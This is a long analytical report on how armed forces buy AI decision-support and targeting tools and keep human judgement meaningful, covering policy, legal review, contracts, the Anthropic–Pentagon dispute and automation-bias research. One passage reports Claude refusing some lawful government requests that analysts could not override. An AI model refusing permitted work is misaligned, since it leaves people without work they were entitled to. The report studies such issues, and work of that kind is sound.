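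In November 2025 the ministry also began a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A model could do well on all four even if the product built around it gave its operator a cluttered screen and no time to object, so a good result does not replace a trial with operators. Such trials are pressing because the ministry wants a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that cuts the time between detecting and attacking a target from hours to minutes.

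Japan's Ministry of Defense published a guideline in June 2025 on the responsible use of AI in the research and development of defence systems. Research and development come before most purchases, when engineers can still change where a person intervenes. The guideline should be most useful for systems that Japan develops itself, since finished products from abroad are already past the stage when such advice is easiest to follow.

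### Units that buy for themselves

In Ukraine's Brave1 market, units do their own buying, so the users make the decision. The state set up Brave1 in April 2023 to connect the armed forces with technology companies and to speed up development and testing. Ukraine was short of tanks and artillery and needed cheap drones to compensate.

A unit that dislikes one product's controls can buy another, which gives suppliers a strong reason to care what operators think. But the unit does not specify the controls itself, and suppliers can learn little from a purchase about which feature decided it. If a unit picks a drone for its longer range despite a poor override, the supplier may conclude that operators do not mind the override.

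The war also limits what units can choose. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine has used drones that carry out part of an attack autonomously. An operator cannot veto an attack once the link fails, so she has to use her judgement beforehand, when choosing where to send the drone and what it may attack.

Companies must reportedly put their technology through a legal and ethical review before Brave1 will fund or market it, though Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how the review works. The Ministry of Digital Transformation has said it does not intend to propose regulation of AI in the defence sector, because it wants innovation without such constraints. People who are not party to the sale therefore depend for much of their protection on a review that outsiders cannot assess. As with risk thresholds, the buying unit has no authority to accept risks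 on behalf of civilians, even though it knows its own needs best.

### What officials do with the rules

Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI, and two American examples show why. The Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and in a January 2026 memorandum Hegseth told his department to become an "AI-first" force. The Pentagon has guidance on responsible purchasing, but its public documents do not explain how officials can follow it on such a timetable.

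In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved with a different AI project. The projects' uses included identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

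The review covered ten of more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Its finding about requirements is still the most worrying for human intervention, because the level is probably easiest to set in the specification. The finding about monitoring suggests that staff on some programmes may not learn what operators discover later. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and lack the status of a department instruction. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that teaches these guidelines, and by February 2026 it had filled three.

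### What a legal review can ask

A legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I must establish whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The article does not mention operators or prescribe a level of human intervention. But the word "some" allows a reviewer to reach a conditional result. She could find that an army may lawfully use a system in open desert, but near a town only if a person approves each target.

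To reach such a result, she has to know who makes the judgements that the law of war requires. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises these as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions. If the army relies on a person for any of them, the review can reasonably examine whether that person can do it.

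| Question for the reviewer | What she would look for in the invented tool |
|---|---|
| Who decides that an object is a lawful target? | Whether the receiving officer makes a fresh judgement or assumes that the operators have made it |
| What can that person see? | The original footage, or only the label "launcher" |
| How long does she have? | The time left for each object when several arrive together |
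| What happens if nobody responds? | Whether the object waits, as at level 2, or goes forward, as at level 3 |
| Can someone stop everything? | Whether one action also recalls objects that have already reached the officer |

Operators are the best source for several of these answers. For example, the supplier's manual might show that the officer can open the original footage, but only operators could tell the reviewer that it takes 40 seconds to load, so nobody opens it. Article 36 does not require the reviewer to ask them.

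A decision support system may also escape review altogether. Goussac and Boulanin explain that the protocol defines neither "new" nor "weapons, means and methods of warfare", and that not every military use of AI may qualify. A lawyer could argue that the invented tool only organises information, as a map or a filing system does. Another could answer that using it to find 120 possible targets an hour is a new method of warfare. The second argument seems stronger the more the attack depends on the tool's output, but there is no agreed definition to settle the question.

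Lawyers who agree that a system needs a review may still disagree on when to review it. AI developers change their products repeatedly, and it is unclear how much change makes a system "new" again. The American directive handles this better for weapons, since it requires a new senior review after substantial changes to the algorithms. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its directive provides for a legal review of weapons that need senior approval.

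Reviewers are also under pressure to work quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memorandum on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed in September 2026. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need, and passive sensors and other non-weapons do not need a lengthy review. Ten days is long enough for a lawyer to read the results of a trial with operators but hardly long enough to arrange one, so the buyer would have to run the trial earlier and include the results in the file.

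One principle in the memorandum does favour operators. Under it, acquiring or delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the necessary people, permissions and training. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version on November 10, so buyers should check these terms against it.

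### The 2026 review conference in Geneva

States set no new international standard on human judgement or control when they reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026. The treaty restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that its parties ended their Seventh Review Conference on November 21 by giving government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend its legal status. Before the conference, they had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled whether it would be legally binding.

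Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a new measure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

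For decision support, the scope of these talks matters more than their pace. They concern autonomous weapons, whereas the invented tool passes its objects to an officer. Even a strict treaty with this scope would probably not cover the tool at any level, including level 4. To cover it, states would have to extend the talks to software that prepares a human decision.

### Contracts, finished products and updates

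A contract can require things of a supplier that no treaty or directive does. Goussac and Boulanin want states to write responsible AI into their requirements and contracts. They also want states to publish their general expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. Suppliers could then design for these expectations from the start.

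The United States' 2022 responsible AI strategy similarly called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies if the military cannot use a product in accordance with its ethical principles. None of these terms directly sets the level of human intervention. Goussac and Boulanin want legal, technical and ethical experts to evaluate products together, but they do not list operators among them. A buyer could easily add operators, and should probably do so before accepting the supplier's error rates, because an error that an operator can spot at a glance is less dangerous than one that looks right.

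Operators have less say over the level of human intervention when armed forces buy finished products. A company that sells the same tool to several customers may refuse to add, for just one of them, an option that requires an operator's confirmation before the tool acts. The buyer can still reject the product, pay for a change or restrict where units use it. If officials ask for adjustable levels of intervention when they invite tenders, suppliers at least learn that the feature can affect whether they win the contract.

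Updates can undo what the parties have agreed. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier provides continuous updates, usually through a cloud platform, instead of a fixed product. Suppose an update makes the invented tool more sensitive, so that it proposes 200 objects an hour instead of 120. The formal level of intervention is still level 2, and an operator must still approve each object. But to keep up, the two operators can now spend an average of only 36 seconds considering each object, down from 60.

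A buyer can guard against this by requiring notice of updates, a right to refuse them, and a new trial with operators when the workload or the pattern of errors changes. NSPM-11 takes a partly similar approach. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that, under the memorandum, contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, and agencies should terminate contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, also lists a restriction on materially modifying systems.

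Whether a rise from 120 to 200 objects counts as a material modification would depend on the contract. The restriction could also delay a fix for a dangerous fault, so a sensible contract would include a fast route for safety corrections. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that the restriction also prevents a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns.

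### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That restriction came during a dispute over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use acquired technology for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate operational uses. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes these positions and what followed. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

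Anthropic argues that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports. A company spokesperson also said that it remained focused on working with the government on national security. The government argued that the restrictions exposed the Pentagon to uncertainty and could cause military technology to shut down during operations, according to ČT24's *Firma Anthropic uspěla u soudu ve sporu s Pentagonem*, which cites Reuters and AFP.

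Courts have ruled differently under different laws. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her remark that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude". In August, she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

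PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the ruling, explains the majority's reasoning. The law in that case covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation, so the Pentagon did not have to show malicious intent. It was enough that Claude might fail to perform a lawful task when commanders needed it. A dissenting judge thought the majority had interpreted "manipulate" too broadly. These rulings concern retaliation and supply chain law, so they settle little about how much human intervention a military system needs.

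Anthropic and the Pentagon each have a reasonable point. Anthropic knows its models' failures better than most customers do, and a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The Pentagon, unlike a supplier, answers to elected leaders for military operations, and a force that depends on several companies could face different limits from each. A supplier's restriction is also a crude way to set the level of human intervention. It can exclude fully autonomous weapons, but it doesn't determine how much time an analyst who uses the model for decision support has to check its work.

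According to the commentary, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. These refusals concern decision support more directly than the argument over weapons does. A refusal interrupts an analyst's work even if the contract permits the request. It may be a sensible safeguard or a mistake, and the analyst may have no way to override it.

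A buyer is better off learning of such limits before units rely on the product. The Week, citing The Washington Post, reported in March that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support bombing in Iran, although the administration had said it would move away from Anthropic's AI. If the buyer lets operators try the model on realistic work during selection, they can report which lawful requests it refused while the buyer can still negotiate the terms or choose another supplier.

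## Experiments on workload, attention and override

Operators who try a product before the army buys it can report which requests it refuses and measure how long a proper check takes. This measurement may show that a promised level of human intervention is impossible.

### The review-time calculation

If a proper check takes 90 seconds, checking the invented tool's 120 proposals an hour would take 10,800 seconds. Two operators working without breaks have 7,200 seconds between them, or 60 for each proposal, so confirm-first would need 150% of their time. Under the veto arrangement, an operator who started a check at once would still be 30 seconds from finishing when the 60-second window closed.

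Nobody checks images for 60 minutes in every hour, because operators also answer the radio, write reports and rest their eyes. If checks can occupy 80% of their time, they have 5,760 seconds, which is enough for 64 proposals. A buyer can work out the staffing for any such tool from four numbers:

operators needed = (proposals per hour × seconds per check) ÷ (3,600 × share of time available for checks)

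For the invented tool, this gives 10,800 ÷ 2,880 = 3.75, so the army needs four operators. If it has only two, it must accept fewer proposals or fewer checks.

| Choice | Full checks an hour | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Two operators, 120 proposals | 64 | 56 proposals wait, or go forward unchecked |
| Four operators, 120 proposals | 120 | Two more trained people on every shift |
| Two operators, at most 64 proposals | 64 | 56 proposals that nobody sees |
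| Two operators who glance at everything for 20 seconds, then fully check the doubtful cases | 37 | Errors that look right at a glance |

Hourly averages hide the time that proposals spend waiting. A standard queueing formula for two people who share one queue is:

average wait = average check time × ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the share of the operators' time spent on checks. The formula assumes that proposals arrive at random and that checks vary widely in length. At 64 proposals an hour, ρ is 0.8 and the average proposal waits 160 seconds before anyone opens it. At 76 an hour, ρ is 0.95 and the wait is almost 14 minutes. If every check took exactly 90 seconds, the waits would be about half as long, but at 64 proposals an hour the average would still exceed the 60-second window. A veto window therefore has to cover the wait as well as the check, or the buyer can require that the countdown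 start only when an operator opens the proposal.

This arithmetic can rule an arrangement out, but it cannot show that one works, because an operator with 90 seconds may not use them to find the tool's mistakes.

### Routine help and performance after a failure

When software takes over more of a task, people often do better while it works and worse when it fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues restate the main evidence for it, their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises as software does more within a stage of the task or takes over later stages.

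Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. They ordered the arrangements within each experiment from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the results followed that order. Tau is +1 if the results follow the order perfectly, −1 if they reverse it and 0 if there is no relation.

| Outcome | Average tau as automation increases | Experiments that measured it |
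|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance on the task after the automation failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

The routine benefit is the best supported of these results. The workload average combines very different results. With more automation, people reported less work in six experiments, more in two, and no clear change in four. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not clearly change in four. A buyer who expects a tool to reduce operators' workload should therefore measure whether it does.

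In the second row of the table, "failure" means only that the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand. An operator notices when her screen goes blank, but if the tool labels a farm lorry as a launcher, she sees nothing on the screen to show that anything is wrong. The team counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness, so the evidence on this more worrying kind of failure is mixed in with other measures in the last row.

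All but four of the experiments used students as participants. The team did its work in 2013, so it found no later studies. None of the software resembled a modern AI model.

### Why help with choosing can do more harm

Six of the 18 experiments compared software that only gathered or analysed information with software that also helped select an action. The trade-off was much steeper in these six, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. However, only two of them measured performance after a failure, and the researchers looked for a boundary between the two kinds of software after the main analysis. The result is a good reason to suspect that the boundary matters, but it is too weak to base a rule on.

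A plausible explanation is that people learn by doing the work a tool would save them, as in the earlier example of the analyst and her drone footage. An operator who has to choose what to do with an object must first understand the situation, and that understanding also prepares her for a failure of the tool. If the tool recommends what to do, she can agree without understanding the situation.

In a 2007 study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, eighteen participants made engagement decisions in a simulation of military targeting, with an aid that either organised the information or recommended a decision. Reliable help made them faster. When the aid was usually right, its occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it organised information. When the aid was wrong more often, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. This suggests that an army with a fairly good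 but imperfect tool may be safer if the tool marks vehicles and leaves operators to decide how to respond.

Imperfect automation can worsen professionals' performance too. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave air traffic controllers an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. When it was imperfect, their detection of conflicts deteriorated significantly. There was a marginal trend towards worse performance when the aid tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to give false alarms.

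The trend is too weak to rely on, but missed objects are a particular problem for the invented tool's operators because they can stop only what it proposes. To find a launcher it missed, they would need the original footage and enough free time to search it.

### The dispute over complex work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, whose doubts about levels of automation came up earlier, tested for the trade-off in a realistic setting and did not find it. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they had licensed nuclear operating crews carry out procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a power plant's control room. The crews used a computerised procedure system in a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and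 Skraaning observed neither the expected change in workload nor the harm to performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued for caution on more general grounds in a reply to David Kaber. They wrote that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind. They argue that the behaviour of a complex system is emergent, so designers should not deduce from laboratory data how people will perform in it. They prefer to learn by observing the complex setting itself.

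Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment did not properly test the effect. In the scenarios, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. A more automated aid could well help a crew manage a fault, but that is little evidence of what happens when the aid itself gives wrong instructions. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

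Their other objections concern the strength of the data. Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to reveal a real difference, and the experiment included no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. The operators' own ratings of how far each version left them out of the loop agreed with the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight. A valve also stayed open in every scenario, so the crews had reason to expect it after the first one.

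The objection about the valve is the most serious one for someone buying decision support. An army needs to know what its operators do when the tool is wrong, and it cannot learn that from an experiment in which the tool always works. The nuclear study still has some value for a buyer, because it suggests that trained crews following an orderly procedure can have a good deal of automation without an obvious loss, but two operators facing a queue of unrelated images have a less orderly task.

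Wickens and colleagues admit that their meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators doing complex work, and they regard the question as open. Both teams want more experiments in realistic settings. A buyer can run a small experiment during evaluation, using its own operators and planting faults in the tool's output, but results from eight crews would support only tentative conclusions.

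### Who follows wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject a system's advice even though it is better than their own judgement.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied how people respond to advice on a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to classify it.

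In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser was described as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right. They wrote the recommendations themselves, so the experiment tested responses to the label "AI" rather than to the output of an AI model.

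People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI might make operators more likely to defer to a tool. But the researchers did not train anyone, and the groups they compared may have differed in other ways as well.

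Participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rates don't measure automation bias directly, because switching was a good idea whenever the person was wrong and the advice was right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring it, and with people who will use such systems. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer, the survey participants changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 9.0%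 of rounds, and the cadets did so in 3.9%.

These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues' model predicted that the public would follow wrong advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Both groups were doing a task where they could see the answer for themselves.

The cadets switched more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in training (4.6%). Whether it was human or AI made little difference to them. Young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Suppliers' test results may therefore be worth showing to operators as well as procurement officials.

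Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better judgement, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the public had answered before most people had tried a chatbot. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but not for everything that leads a person to apply to a military academy or to answer a voluntary survey for a little course credit.

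They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This probably overstates aversion. Their count for the public covers 1,592 rounds, but the design would produce only about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, 45% of them with AI). The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change.

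The experiment's design limits what an army can conclude from it about a targeting queue. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an operator of the invented tool sees the label "launcher" first. The operator could be more biased than the cadets because she has no answer of her own to defend. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it could not show whether cadets would notice an aircraft that the system had failed to report.

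### Too little to do

On a slow shift, operators can lose attention even though they have plenty of time for checks. Suppose the invented tool proposes only ten objects an hour at night, or one every six minutes on average. By the review-time calculation, full checks then take up 900 of the operators' 7,200 seconds, or 12.5%. People who wait for rare events tend to turn their attention to other things, and an operator who has spent half an hour on her emails must recover her picture of the area before she can judge the next image.

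*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* gives some support to this concern. In this 2014 experiment with pilots, partial automation led to faster responses than full automation. The paper concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release for the sake of performance, apart from any moral or legal reason. Making the final decision gave the pilots something to do, which may have helped them stay alert for everything else.

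Research on cars is less uniform. In some of the studies that Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while in others the workload was similar to that of driving by hand. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Drivers are only loosely comparable to image analysts, who have no road to watch, but the mixed findings are a reason not to assume that every quiet shift will harm attention.

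An army could have operators use spare time at night to search some of the footage themselves. This would keep them familiar with the area and is one of the few ways to find objects the tool misses. The trial before purchase should include a long, quiet session as well as a busy one, because operators who work well with the tool when busy may become inattentive on a slow night shift.

### The US Air Force's planning experiments

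In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in which operators worked with software that proposes battle plans. The Air Force team that develops its battle management system led the experiments with partners including the 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit. The published results come from the Air Force, which has an interest in showing that the programme works.

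Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports initial results from the second experiment, held in August 2025, in which machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and created 30 times more options than teams of humans alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with human performance after only two weeks of development. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

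Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and checking them all at 90 seconds each would take 150 hours. No commander will do this, so the software has to select the few solutions a person sees, and its ranking becomes the most important recommendation. If 70% of the solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and an officer choosing among the top five would depend almost entirely on how well the software kept those off her list.

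In the third experiment, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain used tools from six industry teams and one Air Force team in a simulated battle. They developed courses of action, which could include a bomber's route and the refuelling, surveillance and cyber support it needed. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an account written for the Air Force, that the software generated such plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

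This result challenges the belief that people should often override software. An operator who rejects the best tool's plan and makes her own may well replace a good plan with a bad one. But the comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance, and Henley gives no figures for the other tools. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario, which combined several services and domains. Planners who had practised for it would probably have done better. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced events such as an airfield closure by hand.

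How often operators notice a bad plan matters more for setting the level of human intervention, but Henley's account does not give that figure or explain who judged whether a plan was viable. It also does not include the time needed to check a plan. If an operator needs ten minutes to understand a plan that the software made in one, the army saves eight minutes out of 19, which is useful but far from the advertised improvement. If she approves it after 30 seconds, the army saves much more time, but she has hardly examined the plan.

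Operators' trust rose during the third experiment. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, told Henley that she began as a sceptic but came to see some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. This is a sensible way to use a planning tool, because someone who has to finish a plan must understand it. But her description fits poorly with a process that takes a minute. Growing trust is also good only if the tool deserves it. The Air Force would have to plant faulty plans among the good ones to find out whether operators still look for faults.

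Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning outputs that an AI system makes up or gets wrong. The developers had designed the tools to avoid them, and the organisers monitored the outputs. This is encouraging, but a rare fault may easily not appear in a short experiment. Ohlund also warned that language models not trained on military jargon and acronyms remain a risk.

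### Whether newer AI changes these results

Most of the experiments on performance after a failure are more than ten years old and used aids that followed fixed rules. Modern models are more capable and can explain their recommendations in fluent language. An older aid might have explained its recommendation with a list of matching features, which an operator could compare with the image, whereas a well-written paragraph is harder to check and more appealing to believe. CSET warns that large language models can make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations, partly because the models present incorrect information confidently and can fabricate justifications.

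Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen no mistakes for a week has little reason to keep looking for them.

It doesn't follow that the less accurate tool is safer. The number of errors that go forward depends on both the tool and the operator:

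errors that go forward = wrong proposals × share of them that operators fail to catch

Suppose an old tool makes 120 proposals an hour, 10% of them wrong, and alert operators catch 80% of the mistakes. So 2.4 of the 12 wrong proposals go forward each hour. A new tool that makes as many proposals but gets only 2% wrong produces 2.4 mistakes an hour, so the result is no worse even if the operators catch none. If they catch half, only 1.2 go forward. The catch rate would have fallen from 80% to 50%, and anyone who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that the new tool had made the operators dangerous.

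This argument for the better tool depends on its error rate staying at 2%. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and an army may well have to fight in one. If the new tool is wrong in 10% of cases on its first day in an unfamiliar region, operators who have learned to catch only half its mistakes let six an hour through, compared with 2.4 for the old team. A buyer should therefore let operators get used to the tool at its normal accuracy, then raise the error rate without warning and see how many mistakes they catch.

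## Measuring and testing responsibility for assisted decisions

The share of planted mistakes an operator catches measures how well she checks, but not whether she can be held responsible for the decisions she lets through, because she may have lacked the time, information or authority to do better. Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, takes three conditions for moral responsibility from philosophy. A person must control her own decision, know the circumstances in which she makes it, and be able to act on it while events are still unfolding.

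These conditions resemble the toolkit's definition of human agency, but Devitt also considers when ignorance is an excuse. Someone who was badly informed is not to blame unless her own actions kept her from being informed. By this standard, the operator who missed the farm lorry because she was examining another object has a good excuse. Her excuse would be much worse if she had muted the alerts to read her emails.

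A buyer can test for these conditions separately, as described at the end of this section. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to express an operator's contribution as a single number.

### The operator's share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, deal only with causal responsibility, or what a person contributes to an outcome. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits, since anyone who bets on heads will nearly always win. A certain result has an entropy of 0. If the possible results have probabilities p, the formula is:

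H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Douer and Meyer define the operator's share as:

operator's share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Z is the final action and Y is the tool's output. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action for someone who knows only how often each action occurs. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after that person also sees the tool's output. Douer and Meyer attribute this remaining uncertainty to the operator, because nothing else in their model affects the action.

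Suppose a version of the invented tool labels every image either "forward" or "hold", and uses each label half the time. The operator reverses 10% of the labels, equally in both directions. Half of the images still go forward, so H(Z) is 1 bit. But someone who has seen the label can now predict the outcome with 90% confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is:

H(Z|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

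The operator's share is therefore about 47%. It falls to about 8% if she reverses only 1% of the labels, and to 0 if she never reverses one. The share is much larger than the percentage of labels she reverses because it depends on how hard her decisions are to predict from the tool's output.

The result also depends heavily on which images the analyst includes. The operators of the original tool can stop what it proposes but cannot add what it holds back. If an operator stops 10% of the "forward" images and never sees the others, her share falls to about 24% when all images are counted. If the analyst counts only the "forward" images, the tool's output is always the same, so it doesn't help predict which ones she will stop. Her share then rises to 100%, even if she stops only one image in a thousand. A buyer comparing two products must therefore count the same images for both.

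### Disagreement and good judgement

The main objection to the measure is that random disagreement can score as well as sound judgement. Suppose the tool mislabels 2% of the images, again equally in both directions.

| What the operator does | Labels she reverses | Her share | Wrong outcomes per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Finds and reverses every mistake | 2% | 14% | 0 |
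| Reverses labels at random | 2% | 14% | 3.9 |
| Reverses labels at random | 10% | 47% | 11.6 |
| Ignores the tool and tosses a coin | 50% | 100% | 50 |

The perfect checker has the same share as someone who reverses 2% of the labels at random, and a much smaller share than someone who decides by tossing a coin. A buyer who tried to maximise the share would therefore get a very inaccurate targeting system.

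The measure also has a problem when the operator agrees with the tool. If the tool makes no mistakes during a trial, an operator who studies every image for 90 seconds and rightly approves the label has a share of 0, and so does one who approves without looking. Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that neither operator changed anything, but the operator is there to stop mistakes, and the one who looked would have stopped a mistake if there had been one.

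The measure also cannot help a buyer choose between confirm-first and veto. Douer and Meyer calculate the same share for both, because the operator has the last word in both and their model leaves out time. They conclude that the two arrangements do not always differ as much as people think. That may be right when operators have unlimited time, but not when they are too busy to answer every proposal.

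The model is more useful for predicting when an operator can add anything. Douer and Meyer assume that she is rational, knows how accurate the tool is and has some information of her own. They describe accuracy by sensitivity, the ability of a person or tool to tell real targets from things that resemble them. If the tool's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's and both weigh errors the same way, her share drops below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to 0. Her share is 40–60% if the two are equally good and 60–80% if they are equally poor.

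Her share rises again if she and the tool's designers weigh errors very differently. If the designers think missing a launcher is the worst error, but she thinks sending a farm lorry forward is worse, she should follow the tool less often, even though it distinguishes launchers from lorries better than she does. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, such a difference raised the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A supplier's choice of alert threshold can therefore affect how much operators contribute, and operators who take part in the purchase can ask for a different one.

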